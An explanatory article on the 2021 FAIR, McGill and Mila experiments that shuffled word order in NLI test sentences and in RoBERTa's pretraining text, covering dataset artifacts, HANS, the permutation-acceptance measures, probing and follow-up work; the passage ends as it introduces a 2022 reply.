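# Word order and language understanding: UnNatural Language Inference and the shuffled-text experiments at Meta's FAIR and Mila

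## Why researchers shuffled sentences to test language models

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict words from a large body of text. In 2021, researchers at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, published two studies of how scrambling word order affects these models. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the sentences of a reasoning test, and the models still gave many of the right answers. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) shuffled the text from which a model first learns, and the model still did nearly as well on most standard tests. The results cast doubt on the tests as much as on the models, since a high score on a test of language understanding might require very little grammar.

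Koustuv Sinha was first author of both papers, and Joelle Pineau and Adina Williams worked on both. Prasanna Parthasarathi also worked on the first, and Robin Jia, Dieuwke Hupkes and Douwe Kiela on the second. Sinha and Pineau were affiliated with McGill, Mila and FAIR, Parthasarathi with McGill and Mila, and the others with FAIR. The first paper was released as a preprint in December 2020 and won an Outstanding Paper award in August 2021 at ACL, the main yearly conference of computational linguistics. The second was released as a preprint in April 2021 and presented at the EMNLP conference later that year. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Star Montreal AI researcher Pineau exiting Meta*, the company now called Meta hired Pineau in September 2017 to head FAIR's Montreal lab, and she led all of FAIR from March 2023 and announced in April 2025 that she would leave on May 30.

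### The reasoning test and its datasets

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained these three labels to their crowd workers with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors", which must be true if the premise is. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which may or may not be true.

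Many researchers treated natural language inference as a measure of understanding in general, though the task looks modest. In 2017, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg suggested that solving it perfectly would require human-level understanding of language. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) quotes his remark before casting doubt on the datasets used for the task.

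Four of those datasets matter here. SNLI, the Stanford corpus by Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs, and most of its premises are photo captions. For about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more people chose a label. The label that at least three of the five annotators chose became the gold label, which the dataset counts as correct. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set, with genres found in the training data, and a "mismatched" one, with new genres. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI by paying people to write hypotheses that a current model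 would mislabel, then training a stronger model and repeating the process, for three rounds in all. In *OCNLI*, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) built a Chinese counterpart of about 56,000 pairs. Instead of translating English hypotheses, they had native speakers who were studying Chinese or other languages write new ones.

In the MNLI paper, Williams and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model, which uses only the words in a sentence and ignores their order. Their version added up a vector of numbers for each word. It labelled 64.8% of the matched test pairs correctly, compared with 72.3% for the strongest model they tried, which could use word order. Always guessing the most frequent label gave 36.5%. The bag-of-words model therefore achieved roughly four fifths of the strongest model's improvement over guessing without any information about sentence structure.

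### How BERT and RoBERTa learn

Scores on such tests rose quickly after Google released BERT in 2018. In pretraining, Google hid some of the words in a collection of 3.3 billion words of English text and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides, which is why BERT is called a masked language model. Anyone can then fine-tune the model by training it further on labelled examples of one task, such as the pairs in MNLI. RoBERTa, which both shuffling studies used, is a 2019 successor with much the same design.

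Both models are Transformers, networks in which every token (a word or a piece of one) can draw on every other token in the text at once. This design doesn't itself track the order of the tokens, so the designers add a position embedding to each one, a vector that encodes the token's place in the text. Without position embeddings, BERT would in effect be an elaborate bag-of-words model.

To compare models across tasks, researchers around 2019 to 2021 mostly used GLUE, a collection of nine English datasets that includes MNLI and others for judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and identifying ungrammatical sentences. Nie and colleagues note that GLUE did not last long after BERT arrived and had to be followed by a harder version, SuperGLUE. A separate dataset, PAWS, tests word order with pairs of sentences that have nearly the same words in a different order.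 The model must decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. A bag-of-words model could not do this for a pair like "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris", because it cannot tell them apart.

### Grammar or the company words keep

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) offered one influential explanation of BERT's success. Before neural networks became standard, engineers built language software as a chain of steps. One program tagged each word as a noun, verb and so on, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues argued that BERT contains these steps, in roughly this order.

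Their evidence came from probes, which test what a model's internal representations or word predictions reveal about grammar. They froze BERT and trained a small classifier to predict a grammatical label from the vectors for a word or phrase. (This is a parametric probe. A non-parametric probe needs no extra training and only compares the probabilities the model gives to words, such as "are" and "is" after "the keys to the cabinet".) The classifier used a weighted mix of BERT's layers and learned the weights separately for each task. The centre of gravity is the sum of ℓ × s(ℓ) over all layers, where s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ and the weights add up to one. It measures the average depth of the useful information. Parts of speech had the lowest centre of gravity, followed by phrases and grammatical dependencies, then semantic roles, then coreference.

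Individual sentences could depart from the order. In a sports sentence about a player who "smoked toronto", the probes first labeled Toronto as a city and switched to the team only after the word's semantic role became clear. Tenney and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT had learned real linguistic abstractions and was not "simply modeling complex co-occurrence statistics".

The same paper gave reasons for caution. At the bottom layer, before the model had used any context, the probe already tagged 89% of words with the right part of speech, because most words are nearly always the same part of speech. Tenney and colleagues also granted that many cases on their tasks "can be guessed from shallow statistics", and that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the model uses it. The last caveat is the important one, because a model might encode a full parse of a sentence and still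 label the sentence by its vocabulary.

The rival explanation goes back to 1954, when the linguist Zellig Harris proposed what became known as the distributional hypothesis, that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. A program can therefore learn a good deal about meaning from distributional information, the statistics of which words occur together, without any grammar. To fill the gap in "the doctor wrote a ___ for the patient", it helps a lot to know that "doctor" and "patient" are nearby, and less to know which came first. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha and colleagues offer this as their alternative to the pipeline. They even suggest that BERT might be seen as not all that different from word2vec, a 2013 method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. Harris himself, however, wrote in the same 1954 work that "language is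 not merely a bag of words".

### Early warnings

By the time BERT appeared, researchers already had evidence that a model could score well on NLI without seeing the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than guessing, which scores about 34% on SNLI. It got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. Poliak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ten NLI datasets. Their model did better than always choosing the most frequent label on six of them, with 69% on SNLI and 55% on MNLI.

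The crowd workers' sentences contained clues to the correct label. When asked for a false sentence, many workers used "nobody", "no" or "never"; when asked for a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one. The instructions also influenced their wording. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most indicative of entailment in SNLI, and both ideas occur in the example about dogs that every worker had read. When Gururangan and colleagues kept only the test pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, the best of three full NLI models fell from 86.5% to 72.7% on SNLI, and from 77.0% to 64.1% on matched MNLI. Those lower scores are still far above chance, so the models were using some information from the premise, but less than one would infer from their scores on the full test sets.

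The problem has persisted beyond the models of that period. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers picked up the same kind of clue in NLI data written by language models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were still the top signs of a contradiction in SNLI.

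Clues in the hypothesis are one kind of shortcut. Another uses both sentences but not their structure. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were labelling a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occurred in the premise. That rule correctly handles "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". It also gives entailment for "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", which is wrong. (Ellie Pavlick, as it happens, was an author of both this paper and the one on BERT's pipeline.)

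McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS from 30,000 such template sentences. Half follow the word-overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it, and half break it. They trained four models on MNLI, and all four did well on MNLI but nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS. BERT did best on the word-overlap cases, but scored 0% where the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

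McCoy and colleagues put much of the blame for BERT's failures on MNLI, whose training set has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set made the failures less severe. McCoy and colleagues did not think BERT was unable to tell a subject from an object, because Goldberg had found that the same version was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires that distinction. If they were right, BERT had the grammar available, but fine-tuning on MNLI did little to train the model to use it.

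Allyson Ettinger, a linguist at the University of Chicago, tested shuffling directly in *What BERT is not* (2019). Ettinger used 34 short items from a psychology experiment, each made up of two sentences with the last word missing. In one, somebody catches a pass and scores a touchdown, and the second sentence says that he loves a good game of something. The larger version of BERT guessed the expected word first in 35.3% of the items. When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, this fell to 17.4%, averaged over 100 shuffles. Counting any of the model's top five guesses, accuracy fell less, from 52.9% to 39.2%.

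So word order mattered to BERT's predictions, but it still predicted the expected word in some shuffled items. Many of these contained a word that nearly gives the answer away, like "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess. The test had only 34 items, and the drop in correct first guesses amounts to about six of them, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Another of Ettinger's tests suggests that BERT does use word order. It used pairs with the same words in a different order, like "which customer the waitress had ___" and "which waitress the customer had ___". In 86.4% of the items, the larger BERT gave the expected verb a higher probability in the order where it made sense. The margin was often tiny, though, and exceeded one percentage point in only 43.2% of the items.

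### Why word order makes a good test

All this made it hard to assess the claim that models "know syntax", partly because people meant different things by it. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha and colleagues argue that knowing English syntax requires, at a minimum, sensitivity to word order, because English uses order to show who did what to whom. They limit the claim to languages like English and Mandarin Chinese, since in a language such as Latin, word endings show much of this instead. People meet the requirement. Psychologists have known since the nineteenth century that readers identify and recall words more easily in a normal sentence than in a jumbled one, which they call the sentence superiority effect.

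Researchers randomly shuffle the words of a sentence so that none keeps its original position (the papers call the result "permuted"), then check whether the model's answer changes. A changed answer would not prove much, because shuffling would also affect a model that had only memorised common word pairs. An unchanged answer is more informative, but it has two possible explanations. The model may never have learned to use word order, or it may have learned to but rarely need it for the task, as was perhaps the case with BERT on MNLI. Shuffling only the test sentences cannot separate these explanations, because the model was already pretrained on billions of words in their normal order. Separating them requires shuffling the pretraining text as well.

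## Shuffling the test sentences: UnNatural Language Inference

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha and colleagues took models pretrained on normal text, fine-tuned them on normal MNLI pairs, and shuffled only the test sentences. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, reordering the words of the premise and the hypothesis separately. One MNLI pair has the premise "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" and the hypothesis "There are boats close to bars and restaurants." In one shuffled version, the hypothesis became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and the premise was shuffled too. RoBERTa labelled both the original and the shuffled pair as entailment.

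Because every word must move, a sentence of w words has about w!/e possible orders, where e is roughly 2.718. Six words have 265 such orders, but five have only 44, which is too few to make 100 different versions. Sinha and colleagues therefore dropped any pair containing a sentence of fewer than six tokens. This left 6,655 of the 9,815 pairs in MNLI's matched development set and fewer than four in ten of the SNLI pairs, so the results apply to longer sentences.

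Strictly speaking, a shuffled pair has no correct label. In formal semantics, to understand a sentence is to know under what conditions it would be true. A random string of words has no such conditions, so it can't entail or contradict anything. Sinha and colleagues imagined three ways in which a model might respond:

- Model A treats every shuffled sentence as meaningless and always answers "neutral".
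- Model B tries to make sense of the words, fails, and gives all three labels equal probability.
- Model C works like a bag-of-words model and gives each shuffled pair the same label as the original. It can never score higher on shuffled pairs than on normal ones.

### Four measures of permutation acceptance

To find out which of these the real models resembled, Sinha and colleagues defined a family of measures that they call permutation acceptance. For each pair, they calculated the share of its 100 shuffled versions to which the model gave the gold label of the original. They then summarised these shares in four ways:

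- Ω_max is the percentage of pairs for which at least one shuffled version gets the gold label.
- Ω_rand is the percentage of pairs for which more than a third of the shuffled versions do, a third being what guessing would give on average.
- P^c is the average share over the pairs that the model labels correctly in normal order.
- P^f is the average share over the pairs that the model gets wrong in normal order but right in at least one shuffled version.

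Suppose that a model labels five pairs, with ten shuffled versions of each:

| Pair | Correct in normal order? | Shuffled versions given the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | Yes | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | No | 4 of 10 |
| 5 | No | 0 of 10 |

Ordinary accuracy is 60%. Ω_max is 80%, because every pair except the fifth has at least one success. Ω_rand is 60%, from pairs 1, 2 and 4. P^c is the average of 100%, 80% and 30%, which is 70%. P^f is 40%, from pair 4 alone, since pair 5 never gets the gold label. The model gave the gold label to 25 of the 50 shuffled pairs, so its average accuracy on them is 50%, well below Ω_max. For a pure bag-of-words model, P^c would be 100% and P^f would be 0%.

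### The results

Sinha and colleagues tested three Transformers (RoBERTa, BART and DistilBERT) and three older networks (InferSent, a ConvNet and a BiLSTM). They trained all six on MNLI, and trained separate models on OCNLI for the Chinese test. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model and test set | Accuracy in normal order | Ω_max | Ω_rand | P^c | P^f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI matched | 90.6 | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 | 38.3 |
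| InferSent, MNLI matched | 65.8 | 90.4 | 71.2 | 84.2 | 35.9 |
| ConvNet, MNLI matched | 63.1 | 92.6 | 68.4 | 77.3 | 34.0 |
| BiLSTM, MNLI matched | 66.2 | 92.5 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 35.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, OCNLI (Chinese) | 78.4 | 98.8 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 33.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, ANLI round 1 | 45.6 | 89.7 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 28.6 |

The models behaved most like C, the bag-of-words model, but they also labelled some pairs correctly only after shuffling, which C cannot do. The older networks had a higher P^c than RoBERTa on MNLI and so were more like a bag of words, even though a BiLSTM processes a sentence one word at a time. The Chinese results were much like the English ones, so the effect isn't specific to English or to the way the models split English words into tokens.

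### How much the 98.7% means

Sinha and colleagues wrote that accuracy on MNLI could rise from about 90% to 98.7% (Ω_max) "merely by permuting the word order". But they acknowledge that finding the successful shuffle requires knowing the gold label in advance, so nobody could use this to get better answers.

There is a more serious problem. Imagine a program that picks one of the three labels at random for every shuffled version. Its chance of missing the gold label 100 times in a row is (2/3)^100, which is practically zero. Its Ω_max would therefore be about 100%, higher than RoBERTa's. (Sinha and colleagues note that Ω_max approaches 100% as the number of shuffles grows, which is why they fixed the number at 100.)

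P^c and Ω_rand are more informative. The random program would have a P^c of about 33% and an Ω_rand somewhat below 50%. RoBERTa scores far higher on MNLI, with a P^c of 70.7% and an Ω_rand of 79.4%. For more than a tenth of the pairs in MNLI and SNLI, all 100 shuffled versions got the gold label, which would almost never happen by chance.

On ANLI, however, RoBERTa's results look a lot like guessing. Its P^c and P^f are both within six points of a third, and its Ω_rand is no better than the random program's. Sinha and colleagues call the increase from 45.6% to 89.7% "drastically increased cross-dataset generalization", but 100 tries at each pair would produce a similar increase without any generalization.

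Sinha and colleagues argue that the correct answers weren't due to chance because the models were confident. A model guessing like Model B would spread its probability evenly over the three labels, but on the shuffled MNLI and SNLI pairs that the Transformers labelled correctly, they put most of the probability on one label. This rules out Model B, but not a model that confidently predicts "entailment" for one shuffle and "contradiction" for the next, depending on accidents of the arrangement. Sinha and colleagues also point out that neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar input. The high P^c is therefore better evidence against chance than the confidence is.

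Average accuracy over all shuffled versions is easier to interpret than any of the four measures. Weighting P^c and P^f by the number of pairs behind each gives an average of roughly 67% for RoBERTa-large on MNLI. In an appendix to their second paper, Sinha and colleagues reported this average directly for the smaller RoBERTa-base, again with 100 shuffles per example. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 68.1% on MNLI and from 94.5% to 62.2% on PAWS, the dataset designed to test word order. A RoBERTa model with no pretraining gets 56.6% on normal PAWS pairs, so shuffling removed most of what RoBERTa-base had learned on that dataset.

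The models thus tolerate shuffling, though it does lower their accuracy. On MNLI, RoBERTa-base kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Some of that is unsurprising, since shuffling leaves clue words like "never" in the hypothesis.

Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from the shuffled input being unfamiliar, rather than from missing information. When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on shuffled MNLI pairs, it labelled 80.0% of the shuffled test pairs correctly. The words alone therefore contain enough information to label about 80% of the pairs correctly, and the model fine-tuned on normal sentences failed to use some of it.

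### Training on shuffled pairs

If word order matters so little for MNLI, a model should also be able to learn the task from shuffled examples. In "UnNatural Language Inference", Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words in each MNLI training pair once, trained models on the shuffled pairs, and tested them on normal sentences. RoBERTa-large still reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 90.6% after normal training. BART's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 86.2%, and DistilBERT's from 80.0% to 76.0%.

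UnNatural Language Inference takes the models' success on MNLI after training on shuffled sentences as further proof that they work like a bag of words, but the experiment doesn't establish that. All three models had seen normal word order throughout pretraining and may have drawn on it when tested on normal sentences. The safer conclusion is that a pretrained model can learn MNLI nearly as well from shuffled examples as from normal ones. This did not carry over to the first round of ANLI, where RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 45.6% to 36.7%, close to guessing.

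### Which shuffles the models accepted

Fragments of normal word order that survived the shuffling can't be the main reason the models often gave the gold label. Sinha and colleagues counted how many pairs of adjacent words each shuffled sentence shared with the original. The models gave the gold label more often when the overlap was greater, but even for the sentences with the least overlap, the Transformers gave it about 66% of the time.

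They then looked at the parts of speech around each word. The verb "buy", for instance, usually has nouns near it. For every word in the training data, they found which parts of speech most often occurred within a few positions of it. They did the same for each word in a test sentence and measured how much the two lists overlapped. A sentence's score is the average overlap across its words. Dividing the shuffled version's score by the original's shows how well the shuffling preserved the usual parts of speech around each word.

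Acceptance rose with this ratio for the three Transformers but stayed level or fell for the older networks. Sinha and colleagues suggest that Transformers might be partly reconstructing the original sentence, using what they have learned about each word's usual neighbours. That would be a kind of grammatical knowledge, and evidence against the view that RoBERTa is a pure bag-of-words model. The result is only a correlation, though, and the researchers say it needs further verification.

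### Similar findings on other tasks

Two other groups did much the same experiment at about the same time. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers. They left out MNLI because it has three. They shuffled only one sentence in each example and used only examples that the model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of each answer. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. On five of the six tasks, between 76% and 89% of the answers stayed correct after shuffling.

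The sixth task was CoLA, in which the model must identify ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy fell to 50.7% because the models labeled nearly every sentence ungrammatical. That was the right response to shuffled text, and it means that BERT and related models can detect disordered words when their fine-tuning task requires it.

Pham and colleagues then examined what the models used instead of word order. In film reviews, a single word was often enough to determine the label. When the most influential word in a sentence was positive, like "thrilling", the correct label was always "positive". For QNLI, where the model must decide whether a passage answers a question, they studied RoBERTa's attention heads, the components that determine which tokens draw on which others. Of the 144 heads, 15 matched similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their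 positions. Disabling these 15 reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. So at least on this task, much of the model's tolerance for shuffling comes from matching similar words.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tried nine ways of making a text meaningless, including shuffling it, reversing it, and replacing its less important words with random ones. They altered one sentence of each pair and counted how often RoBERTa-base gave the same label as before, whether or not that label had been correct. On MNLI, the label stayed the same for 79.4% of pairs when they shuffled the words and 79.1% when they put them in alphabetical order. The model's average confidence was about 95% on altered MNLI pairs and 98% on normal ones. Three standard methods for making a model's confidence more realistic had little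 effect on how often the labels stayed the same.

Parthasarathi, Sinha, Pineau and Williams, all members of the original group, extended the question to translation in *Sometimes we want translationese* (2021). They reordered the words in sentences using parts of speech and grammatical structure, and the translation systems could often still produce the correct translation of the original sentence.

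### How people do with shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues expected people to find shuffled pairs much harder than the models did. They gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts in natural language inference, one of whom was a linguist. Half came from pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in normal order and half from pairs it had labelled incorrectly. One expert gave the gold label 58.1% of the time and the other 37.8%. The researchers concluded that both had done much worse than RoBERTa.

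That comparison is unfair because they had chosen only shuffled versions that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so it was guaranteed to score 100% on these 200 pairs. A fairer comparison uses RoBERTa's averages over all shuffles, which are 70.7% for the first half of the sample and 38.3% for the second, or about 55% overall. The higher-scoring expert did slightly better than that. This comparison is still rough, since shuffles that RoBERTa got right may also be easier for people. With only two people, whose scores were 20 points apart, the experiment is weak evidence on whether humans are worse than RoBERTa at this task.

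Gupta and colleagues used more people and found a larger effect. They asked crowd workers to label 450 altered NLI examples after trying to reconstruct them mentally. The workers chose the correct label for 35%, about the rate of guessing, compared with 77% for normal examples. But only 50 of the 450 were random shuffles, and others were missing words, so the 35% doesn't measure the effect of word order alone.

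### Training models to reject shuffled text

The models were highly confident about shuffled sentences when their confidence should have been low, so Sinha and colleagues tried to reduce it. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the normal MNLI pairs together with one shuffled version of each. The training encouraged the correct label for normal pairs and maximum entropy for shuffled ones, which means spreading probability as evenly as possible over the three labels. Accuracy on normal MNLI pairs stayed about the same, at 90.8%, while Ω_max fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Ω_max was also about 33% on the other datasets after this training.

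The retrained RoBERTa probably recognised shuffled text and nearly always gave it the same label, much like Model A. A model that gave every shuffled pair one label, say "neutral", would have an Ω_max of about 33% on a test with equal numbers of the three labels. If RoBERTa's choice had varied from one shuffle to the next, Ω_max would have stayed near 100%. Sinha and colleagues saw room for further improvement because no score came close to 0%, but an Ω_max of 0% wouldn't be better, since the model would have to avoid the gold label every time.

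Gupta and colleagues tried a similar entropy method, but had more success with a fourth label, "invalid". With it, RoBERTa-base recognised 97.1% of their altered MNLI examples, and its accuracy on normal ones fell by about two points, to 85.4%. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to tell real sentences from ones with two words swapped, then trained it on the GLUE task. This made the models considerably more sensitive to shuffling, but it raised average accuracy on normal sentences by one point at most and lowered it slightly for film reviews. Sensitivity to word order evidently helps little on these tasks.

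Recognising a shuffled sentence is also much easier than using word order to understand a normal one. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, trained BERT with an "invalid" label and as many shuffled examples as normal ones. The model then labelled as invalid over 99% of MNLI pairs in which they had shuffled the words of either sentence, and only about 1% of normal pairs.

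They also ran it on HANS, the word-overlap test. When the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise but did not follow from it, accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1%. When the hypothesis was a complete grammatical unit of the premise, accuracy rose only from 2.7% to 11.5%. Learning to spot scrambled text helped BERT with normal sentences, but the model still got most of these cases wrong.

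## Shuffling the text a model learns from

In their second paper, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence of the pretraining text to test whether RoBERTa needs normal word order in pretraining. If masked language models succeed because they learn something like the old pipeline of parsing steps, a model trained only on shuffled sentences should do badly. Shuffling should do little harm if they succeed mostly through distributional information, meaning which words occur together, because each sentence still contains the same words.

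### The pretraining texts

The researchers used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, and 16 GB of text from books and English Wikipedia. Each training run took up to 72 hours on 64 GPUs, and they trained each version three times from different random starting points. They compared:

- a natural model, which learned from the normal text;
- four shuffled models, which learned from sentences with their single words, or chunks of two, three or four words, in random order;
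- a frequency model, which learned from words drawn at random according to how common they are, so that its text had no information about which words go together;
- a position-free model, which learned from the normal text but had no position embeddings;
- an untrained model, with random weights.

The chunk shuffling works like this. Take a sentence from the Wikipedia text about a genus of plants:

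> All species of "Datura" are poisonous, especially their seeds and flowers.

For chunks of four, the program picks a random run of four words and joins them into one unit. It repeats this with the remaining words until there is no run of four left. Here it made two chunks and left three single words:

> [All] [species of "Datura" are] [poisonous,] [especially their seeds and] [flowers.]

It then shuffled these five units so that none kept its place:

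> flowers. poisonous, species of "Datura" are All especially their seeds and

Shuffling the single words gave a much less readable result:

> seeds and species of poisonous, "Datura" their are All flowers. especially

After pretraining the models, the researchers fine-tuned and tested them all on normal sentences. The models pretrained on shuffled text therefore received ordinary English only in the examples for each task.

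### Small losses on most tasks

These are some of the results, in percent correct:

| Pretraining | MNLI matched | PAWS | QQP (duplicate questions) | SST-2 (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 86.1 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Shuffled chunks of four | 83.8 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 92.5 |
| Shuffled single words | 82.6 | 89.7 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9 | 58.6 | 85.6 | 83.2 |
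| No position embeddings | 63.4 | 57.2 | 87.8 | 83.2 |
| None (untrained) | 65.7 | 56.6 | 81.5 | 82.0 |

Across all the tasks scored by accuracy, the model trained on shuffled single words averaged 3.3 points below the natural model, and the one trained on shuffled chunks of four words averaged 1.3 points below. The frequency model averaged 18 points below. Most of the natural model's advantage over the frequency model therefore came from training on which words occur in the same sentence rather than on their order.

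Averages in points can be misleading because an untrained model already does well on some of these tasks. The share of pretraining's benefit that remains after shuffling is more informative. On MNLI, natural pretraining raises accuracy by 20.4 points over the untrained model and fully shuffled pretraining raises it by 16.9, or 83% as much. The share is 87% on PAWS but only 72% on film reviews, where the loss of 3.3 points seems small.

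CoLA, the test of spotting ungrammatical sentences, is the GLUE task that most obviously depends on word order, but its results are too erratic to use. A score of 0 means no relation to human judgements and 100 means a perfect match. The natural model scored 52 with a standard deviation of 21, the model trained on chunks of two scored 51, the one trained on chunks of four scored 35 with a standard deviation of 32, and the fully shuffled one scored 31.

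The standard RoBERTa also trained on ten times as much text, for five times as many steps. The gap between natural and shuffled pretraining could differ at that scale.

### What fine-tuning teaches

A shuffled model might do well because the task doesn't require word order, or because it learns the necessary word order during fine-tuning. To find out, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples too, while still testing on normal sentences:

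| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | MNLI | PAWS | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 86.1 | 94.5 | 52.4 |
| Natural | Shuffled | 83.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| Shuffled | Natural | 82.6 | 89.7 | 31.1 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 79.9 | 73.3 | 24.5 |

Models need little word order to do well on MNLI, in either pretraining or fine-tuning. On PAWS, word order matters far more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A model pretrained only on shuffled English can still learn to classify most of the sentence pairs correctly from normally ordered PAWS examples, while a model pretrained on normal English does much worse if the fine-tuning examples are shuffled.

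This doesn't mean that the natural model had learned no word order in pretraining. Shuffling a PAWS pair removes most of what determines its label, so whatever the model knew about order was of little use on the shuffled examples. The score of zero on CoLA has a similar explanation, since shuffling makes the grammatical sentences ungrammatical too. PAWS may also be easier than it looks. Sinha and colleagues cite Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger, who found that the distance between the swapped words gives a clue to the label.

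Normal word order in pretraining helps most when a model has few examples for fine-tuning. In an appendix, Sinha and colleagues measured how efficiently each model learned a task from between 64 and 10,000 examples. The natural model learned most efficiently throughout, and its advantage was particularly large on PAWS, CoLA and RTE (another inference dataset). They concluded that fine-tuning on large datasets had mostly cancelled out this advantage in the main results.

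### Two kinds of probe disagree

To test whether the shuffled models know less grammar, Sinha and colleagues first trained a small classifier to parse sentences using each model's representations. The classifier had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the verb for a subject. This is a parametric probe, like the ones Tenney and colleagues used as evidence that BERT contains the classical pipeline.

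The researchers also ran non-parametric probes. One used Wikipedia sentences collected by Tal Linzen and colleagues, in which at least one other noun stands between the subject and its verb. They hid the verb and checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pretraining | Parsing probe (% of words) | Correct verb form preferred (%) |
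|---|---|---|
| Natural text | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled chunks of four | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled chunks of three | 85.9 | 64.6 |
| Shuffled chunks of two | 84.7 | 61.3 |
| Shuffled single words | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn by frequency | 80.1 | 65.4 |

The chunk-shuffled models and the natural one get nearly the same results on the parsing probe, but their results differ clearly on the verb test. The models differ even more in confidence. On sentences with one intervening noun, the natural model gave the correct form an average of 25 percentage points more probability than the incorrect one, while the fully shuffled model gave it less than 0.1 points more.

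The frequency model was not trained on sentences, so it can't have learned English grammar, yet the parsing probe parsed 80.1% of the words correctly using it. The probe must have learned much of the parsing itself from its roughly 40,000 training sentences. When Sinha and colleagues replaced it with a stronger parser, the differences between the models disappeared, and the natural model scored slightly below the others, at 95.4%. A good score on such a probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar, unless a model that could not have learned grammar scores much worse.

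The verb test has weaknesses too. It tests shuffled models on normal sentences, which they have never seen, without letting them adapt. The frequency model also scored higher than the fully shuffled one, which makes no sense if the test measures grammar. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the tiny probabilities these models give to both verb forms, which make the comparison unreliable. On another set of sentences, which replaces the original words with random ones of the same grammatical type, the natural and fully shuffled models both scored about 68%, with large variation between training runs. The natural model's wide lead over all the others on Linzen's sentences is convincing, but the test is too unreliable to rank the other models.

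Later work supports the distrust of trained probes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of parsing probe on 32 models and compared the results with scores on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The probe scores did not significantly predict the BLiMP scores. Whether a probe found the link between a subject and its verb was only weakly related to whether the model chose the right sentence. Trained probes are nonetheless very common. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, analysed 147 studies that use probing.

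### Traces of order in the shuffled text

The main reply to the pretraining experiment was *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, by Abdou, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and Søgaard (2022). They argued that the models trained on shuffled text had still learned something about word order, because the text contained traces of it.

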